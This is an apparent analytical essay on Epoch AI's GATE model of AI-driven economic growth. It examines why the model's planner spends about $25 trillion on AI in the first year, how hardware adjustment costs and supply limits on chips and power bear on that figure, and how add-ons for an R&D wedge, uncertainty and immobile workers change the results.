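| Workers stay | 1.73 times | 43% higher | 73% higher |
| Workers move | 2.47 times | 80% higher | 147% higher |

By default, GATE assumes that workers move instantly and at no cost. An optional setting prevents them from moving at all. *GATE* describes these as opposite extremes, with reality somewhere in between.

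Stronger bottlenecks reduce the gains but do not remove them. At ρ = −5, the strongest bottleneck in the paper's range, output with existing capital rises by 5% if workers stay in their current jobs and by 32% if they change jobs. Potlogea and Ho likewise found that bottlenecks much tighter than the default typically did not prevent a surge in growth.

The planner has less to gain in the default run than in the table, because AI can already do 10% of tasks at the start. Raising that share to 30% increases output with existing capital by about 51% if workers move and 29% if they stay.

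The tasks in that first 10% need so little computing power that the starting stock could supply about three trillion digital workers for them, compared with a human labour force of 3.6 billion. Doubling the stock and using all of it on these tasks would raise world output by about 0.01%. Until training crosses the threshold, the planner's spending on AI adds almost nothing to output, and its value comes from the tasks that AI will be able to do later.

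## Why the model's investor spends about $25 trillion in the first year

GATE's planner spends heavily on AI from the start, before AI can take over any new tasks. Epoch AI has published two figures for first-year spending, both from the model's default settings. The GATE announcement of March 2025 put it at 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year. In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho put it at 24%, or $25 trillion. Neither publication explains why the figures differ.

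Very fast growth follows. The table also includes two estimates that Ege Erdil gave in an interview, the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How Close Are We to AGI?*

| Result of the default run | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of world output in 2027 | 23% | Potlogea and Ho |
| Growth when AI can do 30% of tasks | Above 20% | Potlogea and Ho |
| Share of tasks AI can do when growth passes 30% | About 50% to 70% | Potlogea and Ho |
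| Time until AI has large economic effects | 3 to 4 years | Future of Life Institute Podcast |
| Time until AI can do every task | 10 to 15 years | Future of Life Institute Podcast |

According to the announcement, the world economy can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research.

Epoch AI's own staff listed the 20% share among the model's unrealistic predictions and linked it to the assumption that AI can replace people without robots or other equipment. Potlogea and Ho thought 23% growth in 2027 was extremely unlikely. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* says that figure nearly had its hosts falling off their chairs.

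### Where the money comes from

The world saves about 27% of its output, according to the World Bank figure in *GATE*, which is roughly $30 trillion a year. An AI budget of 24% of output would take almost nine-tenths of those savings. The world also needs nearly all of them to replace worn-out buildings and machines. *GATE* starts with $450 trillion of ordinary capital, and 6.5% of it, or $29 trillion, wears out each year.

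If the planner took all $25 trillion from consumption, it would fall by 31%, from about $80 trillion to $55 trillion. If the planner took the money from ordinary investment instead, consumption could stay the same, but the stock of ordinary capital would shrink by about 5.5% in the first year, which would reduce output by about 2%.

According to the *GATE* announcement, the planner moves substantial resources out of ordinary capital. Under the default settings, it gives up little by doing so. At the start, an extra $100 of ordinary capital adds about $8.60 a year to output but loses $6.50 to wear and tear, a net return of only about 2%. The household requires at least 5%, even if its consumption isn't growing. The planner would therefore let some buildings and machines run down even without AI.

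That conclusion depends on a rough estimate of the capital stock, and the range in GATE is $200 trillion to $1,000 trillion. If the stock were $200 trillion, ordinary capital would return almost 13% at the start, and the planner would give up much more by neglecting it. The planner can't neglect it for long in any case, because buildings and machines become more valuable as the number of digital workers grows.

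### The argument in five claims

Golub advised Epoch AI to include a stripped-down version of the model. He had not come away with an account of its main idea that he could give a colleague on the walk to the parking lot. The explanation that Potlogea and Ho offer for the $25 trillion comes close to such an account. Spelled out, it depends on five claims:

1. People around the world earn about $50 trillion a year from their labour.
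2. AI can eventually do all of that labour.
3. Computing power gives AI the ability to do it.
4. Spending more now makes this happen sooner.
5. The household gains more from the earlier date than it loses by giving up other uses of the money.

The planner would behave differently if any of these were false.

**Labour's earnings.** The $50 trillion indicates how much is at stake, but it isn't the household's gain. The household gains only if AI raises output. If AI took over every job and output stayed the same, the household would lose its wages and receive the same amount as the owner of the AI. How much output rises depends on how much labour matters to production. With GATE's default exponent of 0.65 on labour, doubling effective labour raises output by 57%. With an exponent of 0.4, it would raise output by only 32%, and the planner would have less reason to spend.

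*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews other growth models and concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate but reduce labour's share of income. Wages are therefore a poor measure of the household's potential gain.

The planner would have almost no reason to train better systems if it knew that automation would never get beyond the 10% of tasks AI can do at the start. But partial automation could be enough to justify heavy spending. Automating 30% of tasks raises output by 51%, which is worth more than $56 trillion a year and exceeds the $50 trillion in the argument.

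If progress in AI depended on scientific ideas that arrived at a pace investment didn't affect, rather than on computing power, the planner would wait and buy chips shortly before it needed them, because only about 5% of the computing power bought today would still be available in ten years.

Erdil raised a related doubt on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. Progress towards AI that can do every job might be slower than the progress researchers have measured in algorithms for tasks such as language modelling and computer vision. Chess programs improved in the 1990s, he noted, without bringing such AI meaningfully closer. He thought language models were a better guide because their abilities are more general. Without better algorithms, though, the planner would need up to 10,000 times more physical computing power to automate every task.

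If money could not speed anything up, the planner would keep it for other uses. In Erdil's example, spending twice as much on a power plant might not get it finished much sooner. Research in GATE also responds weakly to money, but the starting budgets are so small compared with world output that the planner can multiply them many times. Raising software research spending from $5 billion to $5 trillion a year, which is less than 5% of world output, makes progress about 2.6 times as fast.

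The planner would let automation arrive later if the household valued getting it earlier less than what it gave up. How much the household values earlier automation relative to that sacrifice depends mostly on how far away the gain is and how rich the household will be when the gain arrives.

### What one year sooner is worth

Suppose automation will permanently add $50 trillion a year to output from some future date, and extra spending brings that date forward by one year. The household receives one additional year of the gain. Its value today is

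$50 trillion × e^(−rT)

where T is the number of years until the extra gain arrives and r is the discount rate.

If the household will be no richer in 20 years than it is now, the right discount rate is 5%, which reflects only its impatience. At that rate, getting a gain that is 20 years away one year sooner is worth about $18 trillion today. If consumption instead grows by 10% a year, it will be 7.4 times higher by then, and an extra dollar will matter much less. The Ramsey rule then gives a discount rate of 5% + 1.45 × 10% = 19.5%, and getting the gain a year sooner is worth only about $1 trillion.

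| Years until the extra gain | Value today at 5% | Value today at 19.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $43 trillion | $28 trillion |
| 5 | $39 trillion | $19 trillion |
| 10 | $30 trillion | $7 trillion |
| 20 | $18 trillion | $1 trillion |

The right-hand column somewhat understates the value of distant gains, because it holds the gain at $50 trillion while the rest of the economy grows. If the gain grew at the same 10% a year, getting it one year sooner would be worth about $7.5 trillion when it is 20 years away. That is still far less than $25 trillion, so for a planner that cared only about a distant date, the first-year spending would be worthwhile only if it brought that date forward by several years.

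The household's preference for spreading consumption evenly over time, which economists call consumption smoothing, therefore gives the planner a reason to invest less. A household that expects to be rich would like to consume more now, much as a medical student might borrow against a future salary. The world as a whole cannot borrow from its future, and investing in AI moves consumption from the present, when the household is relatively poor, to a time when it will be rich.

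Because the household prefers smooth consumption, each further dollar of consumption it gives up also hurts more than the one before. Under GATE's well-being formula, a $25 trillion cut in consumption, from $80 trillion to $55 trillion, is as bad as a loss of about $33 trillion would be if every dollar lost mattered as much as the first. The planner therefore has another reason to take money from ordinary investment before cutting consumption.

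This resistance grows stronger as the economy grows faster. If consumption grew at 23% a year, as output does in 2027 in the default run, the household would require a return of about 38%. The planner still invests so much because early AI spending in the model earns even higher returns, until the spending itself lowers them.

The result is sensitive to the household's aversion to uneven consumption, which can range from 1 to 6 in GATE. With a value of 6 and 10% growth, the discount rate would be 65%. Getting the $50 trillion gain a year sooner would then be worth about $7 trillion if the gain were three years away, and only about $100 million if it were 20 years away.

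### Why the first tasks matter most

The tasks that AI learns first explain more of the first-year spending than full automation does. The next table is based on the paper's defaults and assumes that AI does the automated tasks at almost no cost, that workers move freely to the others, that ordinary capital stays the same, and that consumption rises in proportion to output. The well-being score is zero at today's consumption and cannot exceed about 2.2.

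| Share of tasks AI can do | Capability needed, in effective FLOP | World output | Well-being score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Available at the start | $110 trillion | 0 |
| 30% | 10^31.9 | $167 trillion | 0.38 |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | $290 trillion | 0.79 |
| 70% | 10^34.5 | $674 trillion | 1.24 |

Going from 50% to 70% automation adds almost seven times as much output as going from 10% to 30%, but only slightly more well-being, because the household is already much richer. It also requires more than 400 times as much capability. The planner can get the early gains sooner and at far lower cost.

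The first year's spending can also speed up the early gains much more than it can speed up full automation. About 41% of the computing power bought in the first year is left after three years, but only 1% after fifteen. The training those chips did still counts, but it soon becomes a tiny part of the total. Full automation takes about a million times more training than the starting stock of computing power could do in a year, even with the maximum extra running.

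Early automation helps bring full automation closer because the extra output can pay for more chips and research, as Erdil explained on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. A dollar spent in the first year can therefore affect when full automation arrives, but mostly through the tasks that AI takes over before then.

Potlogea and Ho refer readers to an earlier Epoch AI report, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024), for a mathematical example of why huge upfront investments could make sense. The report examines whether shortages of electric power, chips or data, or delays inside the computing system, will stop training runs from growing, and concludes that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030.

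In GATE, a training run of that size would let AI do about 29% of tasks with the maximum extra compute at runtime, even if algorithms had not improved since 2025. AI might therefore approach the 30% mark by about 2030 without a $25 trillion budget. The growth rates in the default run suggest that AI reaches that mark around 2027 with the planner's spending. If so, the spending produces a gain of more than $56 trillion a year roughly three years earlier.

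Three extra years of that gain would be worth roughly $87 trillion today if consumption grew by 10% a year, and $47 trillion if it grew by 23%. Spending $25 trillion a year for two years would cost about $50 trillion, so the planner's budget is plausible for someone who is certain that GATE's assumptions are true. This estimate leaves out the hardware for running the digital workers, which would make the early gains more expensive, and the further automation that follows, which would make them more valuable.

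The investor's early spending also depends heavily on GATE's link between computing power and automation. An investor who expected a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP to automate only a few more tasks would have little reason to pay for it three years early.

### Spending before revenue

A company that pays for new data centres out of its sales needs a useful product before it can expand much. It can also borrow or sell shares, but investors usually want to see its revenue grow. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* takes the more familiar approach of tying investment to revenue. It expects the most advanced AI models in 2030 to require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, and it considers whether AI companies' revenue could grow enough to justify them.

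GATE's planner knows how much AI will eventually add to output and can immediately transfer resources to AI from the rest of the economy. This lets it spend about $25 trillion on AI in the first year, without waiting for revenue. If spending on computing hardware instead started at $200 billion a year, GATE's estimate of the actual figure, and doubled every year as sales increased, it would take seven years to reach $25 trillion.

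A planner with perfect foresight shortens the slowest part of the process by investing heavily before AI has large economic effects, because it knows those effects will come. Erdil said that OpenAI was forecasting revenue of $100 billion a year by 2029, and that this was nowhere near enough to start the feedback loop between AI and economic growth. He also expected the growth of computing power to slow by about 2030, unless AI was already having large economic effects, because training would become too expensive for the resources available and for what investors were willing to spend.

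The default run's forecast of full automation in 10 to 15 years therefore depends partly on its prediction about spending. Even if GATE were right about every technical question, automation would arrive later in a world that invested less than the planner does. Someone who accepts the model's timeline but expects AI investment to follow revenue would need to rerun the model with lower spending.

Erdil said the main reason for building GATE was that the fixed investment rules in Davidson's earlier model could produce unreasonable decisions when users chose extreme settings. GATE replaces those rules with a planner that maximises well-being, which makes investment decisions consistent with the model's other assumptions. Overly optimistic assumptions therefore lead directly to more spending, even at the default settings.

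## Why the rising cost of fast expansion does not hold spending down

If customers want ten times as many chips by next year, chipmakers have to rush construction, pay overtime and bid against each other for scarce machines, so each chip costs more. Economists call this extra cost per unit of expanding a stock of capital quickly an adjustment cost. GATE includes a very steep adjustment cost for computing hardware, but its planner still spends about $25 trillion in the first year.

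### What haste costs in GATE

Suppose the planner wants hardware that would cost I_q at the base price. It actually pays

I_Q = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × I_q × H / Q)^χ − 1]

As before, Q is the existing stock of computing hardware and H is hardware efficiency. The exponent χ, 4 by default, sets how steeply the cost rises. The timescale a, 2 years by default, sets how quickly the stock can grow before the extra cost becomes serious.

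The formula is easier to read as a price. Let x be twice the yearly expansion rate, where the expansion rate is new hardware as a share of the existing stock. The planner then pays Q/(8H) × [(1 + x)^4 − 1] for hardware with a base price of xQ/(2H). Dividing the first by the second gives the average price as a multiple of the base price:

[(1 + x)^4 − 1] / (4x)

Expanding by 50% a year makes x equal to 1, so the planner pays 15/4 = 3.75 times the base price. Doubling the stock makes x equal to 2, and the multiple is 80/8 = 10.

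In GATE, the penalty for expanding quickly is much smaller for factories, buildings and other ordinary capital. The cost is I_K = I_k + a_K × I_k² / (2K), where K is the capital stock and the timescale a_K is one year. This is the same formula with an exponent of 2, and the average price rises by only half the expansion rate.

| New capital in one year, as a share of the stock | Price multiple, computing hardware | Price multiple, other capital |
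|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 200% | 39 | 2 |

The 30% row shows the cost of keeping the hardware stock constant, because the formula treats replacements for worn-out hardware as additions to the stock.

The evidence is stronger for the two-year timescale than for the exponent. For the timescale, *GATE* cites a study by VerWey of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region. No comparable measurement supports the exponent. Epoch AI chose a cost "substantially steeper" than the quadratic one economists commonly use for ordinary capital, because the chip supply chain is so hard to expand.

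The chip failures in the Titan supercomputer imply a depreciation rate of about 36% a year, which Epoch AI rounds down to 30%. Replacement chips installed in 2017 lasted longer, often more than three years. Failures in one machine built in 2012 are little evidence of how quickly better chips make today's obsolete. A short life need not deter investors, because a new data centre typically earns back its initial cost within a few quarters, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

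Epoch AI's documentation also overstates the milder cost. It says that if investment in one year equals the entire ordinary capital stock, about 70% of the money is lost to adjustment costs. The formula gives a loss of 27%, so the 70% is probably the share left after those costs.

### What $25 trillion buys

The calculation below counts the planner's whole first-year AI budget as hardware spending, although some of it goes to research. GATE's starting stock of compute is 10^28 FLOP a year, and a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP a year at the base price.

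| Hardware spending in the first year | New hardware, in FLOP a year | Average price multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 1.28 × 10^28 | 15.6 |
| $25 trillion | 5.45 × 10^28 | 459 |

Spending 125 times as much buys only about 4.3 times as much new hardware. The larger purchase would cost $54 billion at the base price, so almost all of the $25 trillion goes to the higher price of expanding quickly. Changing the exponent within GATE's range doesn't affect this result much. The same increase in spending buys 6 times as much hardware with an exponent of 3, and 3.5 times as much with an exponent of 5.

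The result is more sensitive to how the model handles time. The table prices the whole year's purchases against the stock on the first day, which fits GATE's one-year steps. If the price instead fell continuously as new chips arrived, spending $25 trillion a year would multiply the stock by about 22 in a year, not about 6. *GATE* reports that different time steps give similar answers as long as they are short enough, but a year seems too long for a stock growing this fast.

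The starting stock also looks too small. Epoch AI began with outside estimates of 1 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP a year and cut them to 10^28 because it doubted that all of this hardware could go to AI training. It made no similar cut for new chips, which it counts at their full theoretical speed. As a result, the opening stock is worth only $10 billion at the base price, one-twentieth of the $200 billion that GATE assumes the world was already spending each year.

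The implied prices are hard to believe. At 15.6 times the base price, an H100 would cost nearly $500,000. At 459 times, it would cost about $14 million, and the planner would own the equivalent of about 2 million of them at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, actual AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity in late 2025, and about 40% of the power went to the chips. That share is enough to run about 17 million H100s at 700 watts each.

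With a starting stock of 10^29, the multiples fall to 3.9 for $200 billion and 88 for $25 trillion. The extra spending then buys 5.5 times as much new hardware, so fast expansion is still very expensive.

### Why the planner pays anyway

A higher price reduces spending only if the buyer cuts the quantity bought by a larger proportion than the price rises, and the planner has strong reasons not to. The last $1 trillion of the $25 trillion makes the stock of hardware about 1% larger at the end of the year. If the stock stays 1% larger from then on, and AI is three years from being able to do 30% of tasks, the planner reaches that point about 11 days sooner. Reaching it is worth $56 trillion a year, so the 11 days are worth about $1.7 trillion when they arrive, or $0.9 trillion today if consumption grows by 10% a year. The last $1 trillion therefore roughly pays for itself, even though it buys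 almost no hardware.

Spending now also makes the next expansion cheaper, because the price depends on growth relative to the existing stock. Suppose the planner wants to add 10^29 FLOP a year of hardware in the second year, at 2025 efficiency. This addition costs $2.5 trillion if the planner spent $25 trillion in the first year, but $37.5 trillion if it spent only $200 billion. Spending more in the first year therefore lowers the two-year total and leaves the planner with more hardware. A planner with perfect foresight knows when it will soon want an enormous stock, so it has to start building before it needs one.

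The adjustment cost may even raise first-year spending. Without it, about $240 billion would buy enough hardware to complete the training needed to automate 30% of tasks in one year. The planner might then buy far more hardware than in the default run and still spend less than $25 trillion. Confirming this would require running the model without the adjustment cost.

The planner can partly avoid the rising cost of fast expansion by spending more on research, which in GATE can grow quickly at no extra cost. Moving $5 trillion of the $25 trillion from hardware to research would reduce the amount of new hardware by only about 6%.

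GATE probably overstates what fast expansion costs society as a whole. Epoch AI justifies the steep exponent partly by the premiums that buyers may have to pay for scarce chips. A premium is a loss to the buyer but income to the chipmaker's owners, and GATE represents both with a single household. The model deducts the full cost, including premiums, from the planner's budget, when it should deduct only the resources that fast expansion uses up, such as extra labour and badly planned factories.

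### Limits that money cannot remove

However steeply costs rise in GATE's formula, the planner can expand at any rate if it pays enough, even to ten times as much hardware by next year. Physical limits rule out some rates no matter how much the planner pays. For example, if a fab takes two years to build, no payment today can produce chips from it next year.

Suppose existing factories could at most double the stock of hardware in the first year. Under GATE's formula, doubling it would cost $100 billion. Spending more on hardware that year would buy nothing, so the planner would stop there. It could still fund research and start building factories for later years, but $25 trillion of AI spending would be much harder to explain. *GATE* acknowledges that its cost formula does not fully capture limits on electricity and chip manufacturing, and that adding them could substantially change when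 and how widely the world deploys AI.

Recent experience with chips shows both kinds of limit. To make an AI chip, chipmakers join a logic chip, which does the calculations, to high-bandwidth memory in a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic chips. They could in principle have obtained about eight times as many logic chips by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but at most about 11% more memory and packaging by outbidding everyone else. With the same designs, no amount of money could have quadrupled that year's output of AI chips.

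Over a longer period, money did help. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, expanded its monthly packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the shortage then moved from packaging to memory, and forecasts that memory supply will stay tight through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, and for the machines inside them.

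By late 2026 the shortage had spread to logic chips. At an event in December, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company had no spare wafers and blamed a lack of chipmaking tools (Shilov 2026, *'Remember his face'*). AMD's chief executive asked for more at the same event. Wei answered that TSMC could not give all its capacity to one customer (何 2026, *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能 魏哲家直言「台積電一片都不剩」*). The toolmaker ASML, whose machines print circuits onto wafers, expects its planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (HardverFokusz.hu 2026, *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása*).

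Prices have not risen enough to clear this queue. Wei told shareholders in June that TSMC would keep its prices stable even though it would be unable to meet demand for a long time, as Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time before …’*. TSMC is rationing its chips, so a customer with more money doesn't automatically get more of them. Other suppliers, including packaging firms and makers of less advanced chips, have raised prices, but some chip designers still have orders and no supply, according to Chen (2026) in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that when hardware is this scarce, organisations "cannot simply buy their way to growth".

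The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more optimistic, judging that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates until 2030, if investment continues. But that judgment rests partly on one company being able to capture a large fraction of the world's AI chips, perhaps 10% to 40%. GATE's planner already controls all of them, so it can't increase its share. It also expands much faster than current rates. In the arithmetic above, its stock grows about sixfold in the first year, while actual AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

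Sources agree less about electricity. A December 2025 article listed in *AI energy use* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that energy is the bottleneck because the grid can't deliver it to the data centres, even though the United States has enough electricity. The Information reported that the grid operator for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, could supply only eight of a possible 20 buildings until it had new transmission lines. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* puts waiting times at two to four years for large transformers and close to seven for gas turbines.

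A developer in a hurry can pay to bypass the grid, for example by generating power on site, but may then have to wait for a turbine. As with chips, power is limited mostly by delays within any one year and increasingly by price over several years.

GATE's formula is therefore more believable for an expansion over several years than for the first year, when the planner can buy hardware that nobody could have built in time. Even with physical delays, the planner would order fabs, transformers and turbines at once, because it would know what was coming. GATE cannot show how much the planner would spend on these orders, because hardware in the model arrives in the same year it is paid for.

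## What happens when the investor knows less or captures less

GATE's planner accepts steep costs because it is certain that automation will follow and it counts all the benefits. Epoch AI built three add-ons, all off by default, that weaken the model's most generous assumptions. One makes the planner underrate research, another makes it unsure how far automation can go, and the third stops workers from changing jobs.

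### An investor that underrates research

GATE includes an R&D wedge to represent the research benefits that companies lose to rivals. The wedge is the factor by which the planner underestimates the effect of research spending, and it can range from 2 to 20. With a wedge of 10, the planner expects $10 billion of research to achieve what $1 billion really would.

*GATE* describes a two-step method for simulating a planner that underestimates the effect of research. The program first finds the best plan for a world in which research is as weak as the planner believes. It then simulates the economy with the true effect of research, while holding the planner to that plan. Chips and algorithms improve faster than the planner expected, year after year, but it never adjusts. Letting it revise the plan every year would take far more computation.

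Epoch AI's documentation says instead that the wedge lowers the real benefits of research too. This doesn't affect first-year spending, because the planner holds the same belief either way, but it would slow later growth.

A wedge of 10 has only a mild effect in GATE because research responds weakly to spending. The speed of progress scales with research spending raised to the power 0.14, so dividing the spending by 10 divides the speed by 10^0.14, or 1.38. The planner therefore expects progress to be 28% slower.

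The planner funds research until the last dollar brings a dollar of benefit. If it values progress as much as before, its research budget falls to the following fraction of the original:

- With GATE's wedge of 10: 10^(−0.14/0.86) = 0.69
- If it collected a tenth of the benefit: 10^(−1/0.86) = 0.07

An investor that collected only a tenth of the benefit would cut research by 93%, while GATE's planner cuts it by about 31%. The 31% figure follows the documentation, which divides research spending by the wedge. But *GATE* says in an appendix that the planner underestimates the returns themselves by that factor, which would produce the larger cut. The paper's formula for the effect of an extra research dollar doesn't show which is right, because it seems to omit a division by the wedge. As written, the formula would make research look about seven times more rewarding.

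The wedge also treats investors who capture less of the reward as if they knew less about future progress. A chip designer that can't stop rivals from copying its work still expects everyone's chips to improve. With the wedge on, GATE's planner expects them to improve slowly, so it has less reason to wait for better chips and could even spend more on today's.

### An investor unsure how far automation can go

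With the uncertainty add-on, the planner considers several possible relationships between training and automation instead of one. They all follow the same line at first, then level off at different shares of tasks, except one that continues to 100%. Users choose up to 20 of them and give each a probability. The planner then picks the plan with the highest average well-being, weighted by those probabilities.

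The planner learns by training larger systems. If it thinks AI may never do more than 30% of tasks, and AI then does 31%, it rules that possibility out and raises the probabilities of the others. Until then its beliefs don't change, however smoothly automation is going.

The documentation gives an example with three possible ceilings:

| Highest share of tasks AI can do | Probability at the start | After AI passes 50%, in the paper | After AI passes 50%, in the documentation |
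|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 30% | 60% | 55% |
| 100% | 20% | 40% | 45% |

The paper keeps the remaining probabilities in proportion, which is the standard rule, while the documentation splits the rejected 50% evenly between the remaining possibilities. The two rules give the same result when there are only two possibilities to begin with.

In every run, automation reaches the highest ceiling on the planner's list. So even a planner that gives full automation a 1% chance will reach it if it trains large enough systems.

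The planner still knows how much training AI needs before it can do any new tasks, and how much each further task takes, up to the ceiling. *GATE* justifies this on the grounds that data would immediately rule out any possibility that departed from the true line too early. But there were no such data in 2025. In the default run, AI cannot do any new tasks until its capability has grown about 230-fold, and the planner must choose its first-year spending before then. Real investors didn't know whether automation would start at that point or only after a thousand times more training. The add-on leaves out this uncertainty, which matters more for early spending than the final ceiling does.

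### Workers who never change jobs

The labour add-on spreads workers evenly over all tasks and keeps them there, rather than letting them move freely to tasks that still need people. When AI takes over a task, the people assigned to it add almost nothing to output. Even people who start work years later go to automated tasks in the same proportion as everyone else.

With the default settings and the existing stock of ordinary capital, this makes output inversely proportional to the share of tasks that only people can do. The table again assumes that AI does its tasks at almost no cost.

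| Share of tasks AI can do | World output if workers move | World output if workers stay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $110 trillion | $110 trillion |
| 30% | $167 trillion | $141 trillion |
| 40% | $215 trillion | $165 trillion |
| 50% | $290 trillion | $198 trillion |
| 70% | $674 trillion | $330 trillion |

Automating 30% of tasks is worth $31 trillion a year if workers stay, compared with $57 trillion if they don't. This lower value should make the planner less eager to spend early.

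Epoch AI modelled only the two extremes because anything in between would require workers to consider when AI will take over each task they might move to. *GATE* acknowledges that this leaves out retraining, job searches and the difficulty of moving to another region. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Fradkin finds neither extreme satisfying. The add-on is still useful as a stress test, since real workers would do better than workers do in the add-on.

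### Results with the add-ons switched on

Potlogea and Ho tested the add-ons with a wedge of 10 and a planner that assigns a 50% chance to each of two outcomes. In one, AI can never do more than 30% of tasks, and in the other it can eventually do all of them.

| Add-ons in use | AI spending in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 24% of world output |
| R&D wedge | Almost unchanged |
| R&D wedge and uncertainty | About 15% of world output |

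They give no first-year figure for uncertainty alone or for all three add-ons together. The 15% comes to about $16.5 trillion, which is still more than 40 times the $381 billion that *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports for the five largest AI spenders in 2025.

The wedge has little effect because it applies only to research. A dollar spent on chips still buys as much computing power, and the planner still counts everything that computing power produces. Even if research made up $5 trillion of the first-year budget, a 31% cut would save only $1.6 trillion, and the planner might spend some of that on chips.

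Uncertainty has a larger effect, but doubt about full automation doesn't affect the early gains. AI reaches 30% of tasks in both outcomes, so the planner is still certain of a gain worth $57 trillion a year. The chance of full automation is also worth a great deal. On GATE's well-being scale, 30% automation scores about 0.38, and no amount of consumption can score more than 2.2. An even chance of 0.38 or 2.2 averages about 1.3, more than three times the score for 30% automation alone.

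Risk aversion adds little caution here. It matters most when a failed investment would leave the household poor, and this household ends up richer than it is today even in the worse outcome. Halving the odds of automating tasks beyond the first 30% still cut the budget by more than a third, so the later tasks also influence the first-year decision.

Computing power falls by less than spending does. Fast expansion is so expensive in GATE that $16.5 trillion buys only about 11% less new hardware than $25 trillion, if all the money goes to hardware.

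Potlogea and Ho find that with all three add-ons turned on, world output still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. They compare this with the fastest growth that East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive (above 30% a year) around the point of full automation.

Once AI can do 40% of tasks, it is past the 30% ceiling, so the planner is again certain that full automation is possible. The planner has less hardware because of its earlier uncertainty, but that uncertainty no longer reduces its spending. Workers who can't change jobs still limit output, though less so as automation advances. Going from 40% to 45% of tasks raises output by 9% even if nobody changes jobs, and going from 90% to 95% doubles it.

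These growth rates also apply only if the planner's doubts turn out to be wrong. If AI could not automate more than 30% of tasks, it would never reach the 40% mark, and growth would slow once the economy had absorbed the gains.

### A belief that would match actual spending

The planner would spend as little as real companies do only if it also doubted the early gains. Suppose it thinks automation will either proceed as in the default run or stop at the 10% of tasks AI can already do. If automation stops there, extra hardware is almost worthless.

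A rough calculation shows how unlikely automation would have to seem. It treats the whole AI budget as hardware spending and assumes that, if automation comes, making the hardware stock 1% larger is worth the same however large the stock is. The planner then keeps buying until the last 1% costs as much as it is worth. Under GATE's cost formula, the cost of that last 1% is proportional to

(1 + x)^3 × (0.7 + x/2)

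where x is twice the yearly expansion rate and 0.7 is the part of the old stock that survives the year. The default budget of $25 trillion shows how much the last 1% is worth to a planner that is certain. A planner that gives automation a 10% chance values it at a tenth of that.

| Chance that automation proceeds as in the default run | AI spending in the first year |
|---|---|
| 100% | $25 trillion |
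| 50% | $12 trillion |
| 10% | $2.4 trillion |
| 5% | $1.2 trillion |
| 2% | $470 billion |
| 1% | $230 billion |

Spending $381 billion corresponds to a chance of about 1.6%. Starting with ten times as much hardware barely changes this figure. The matching chance could be higher if the planner saw a benefit in waiting for the results of one large training run before buying more chips.

This belief is hard to defend as a view about technology. GATE's 10% covers work that computers took over long before modern AI, so the planner would have to be about 98% sure that modern AI will never automate anything more. Epoch AI's documentation says that researchers and economists often disagree about whether AI can do all valuable tasks. Someone who doubts that AI can do them all could still expect it to push automation far beyond 10%.

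Much milder views produce the same spending if the investor also captures less. For example, an investor might see a 20% chance that automation will follow GATE's schedule and expect to collect 10% of the gains, because competition will pass the rest on to customers. Its expected reward is then 2% of what the default planner counts, and it spends about $470 billion. Many other pairs of numbers would fit just as well.

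GATE's add-ons cannot represent this investor, because the wedge reduces only the returns to research. A wedge on the returns to chips would affect spending far more. In his review for Epoch AI, Golub said wedges were easy to add and could have large effects on timelines. A wedge on chips could also represent the taxes on AI profits and limits on AI adoption that Potlogea and Ho say investors may expect.

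GATE also omits the friction of duplicated work. Benzell would divide its training figures by five, because about five leading laboratories each train their own systems. He suspected that this might delay automation by only a year, since computing power grows quickly.

### Whether to tune the model

Potlogea and Ho kept the add-ons optional instead of making the dampened run the default. They wanted to learn what the model predicts, and worried that adding more and more bottlenecks would force it to produce the result they expected. If a modeller expects 3% growth and keeps adding bottlenecks until the model produces it, the result is not evidence for 3% growth, because the modeller would not have stopped at any other number.

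People also disagree about which answer to expect. Potlogea and Ho consider the default run's early growth far too fast, but Greenblatt reported that even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median forecast. If they each tuned the model to match their own views, none of them would learn anything from it.

Benzell is more inclined to treat implausible results as a sign of error. He says that if the numbers produce something silly when combined, either some of them are wrong or people should get ready for an explosion in growth, and he leans towards the first explanation. A year earlier, he had advised Epoch AI to let users set the saving rate instead of having a planner choose it. He found that the most pessimistic settings he could enter still gave 10% growth in 2030, and he thought the model should allow for growth never taking off.

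His objection is more convincing for first-year spending than for growth. Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow in 2035, so tuning the model to match a guess adds no information. But we can observe spending in 2025, and the default run misses it by a factor of more than 60.

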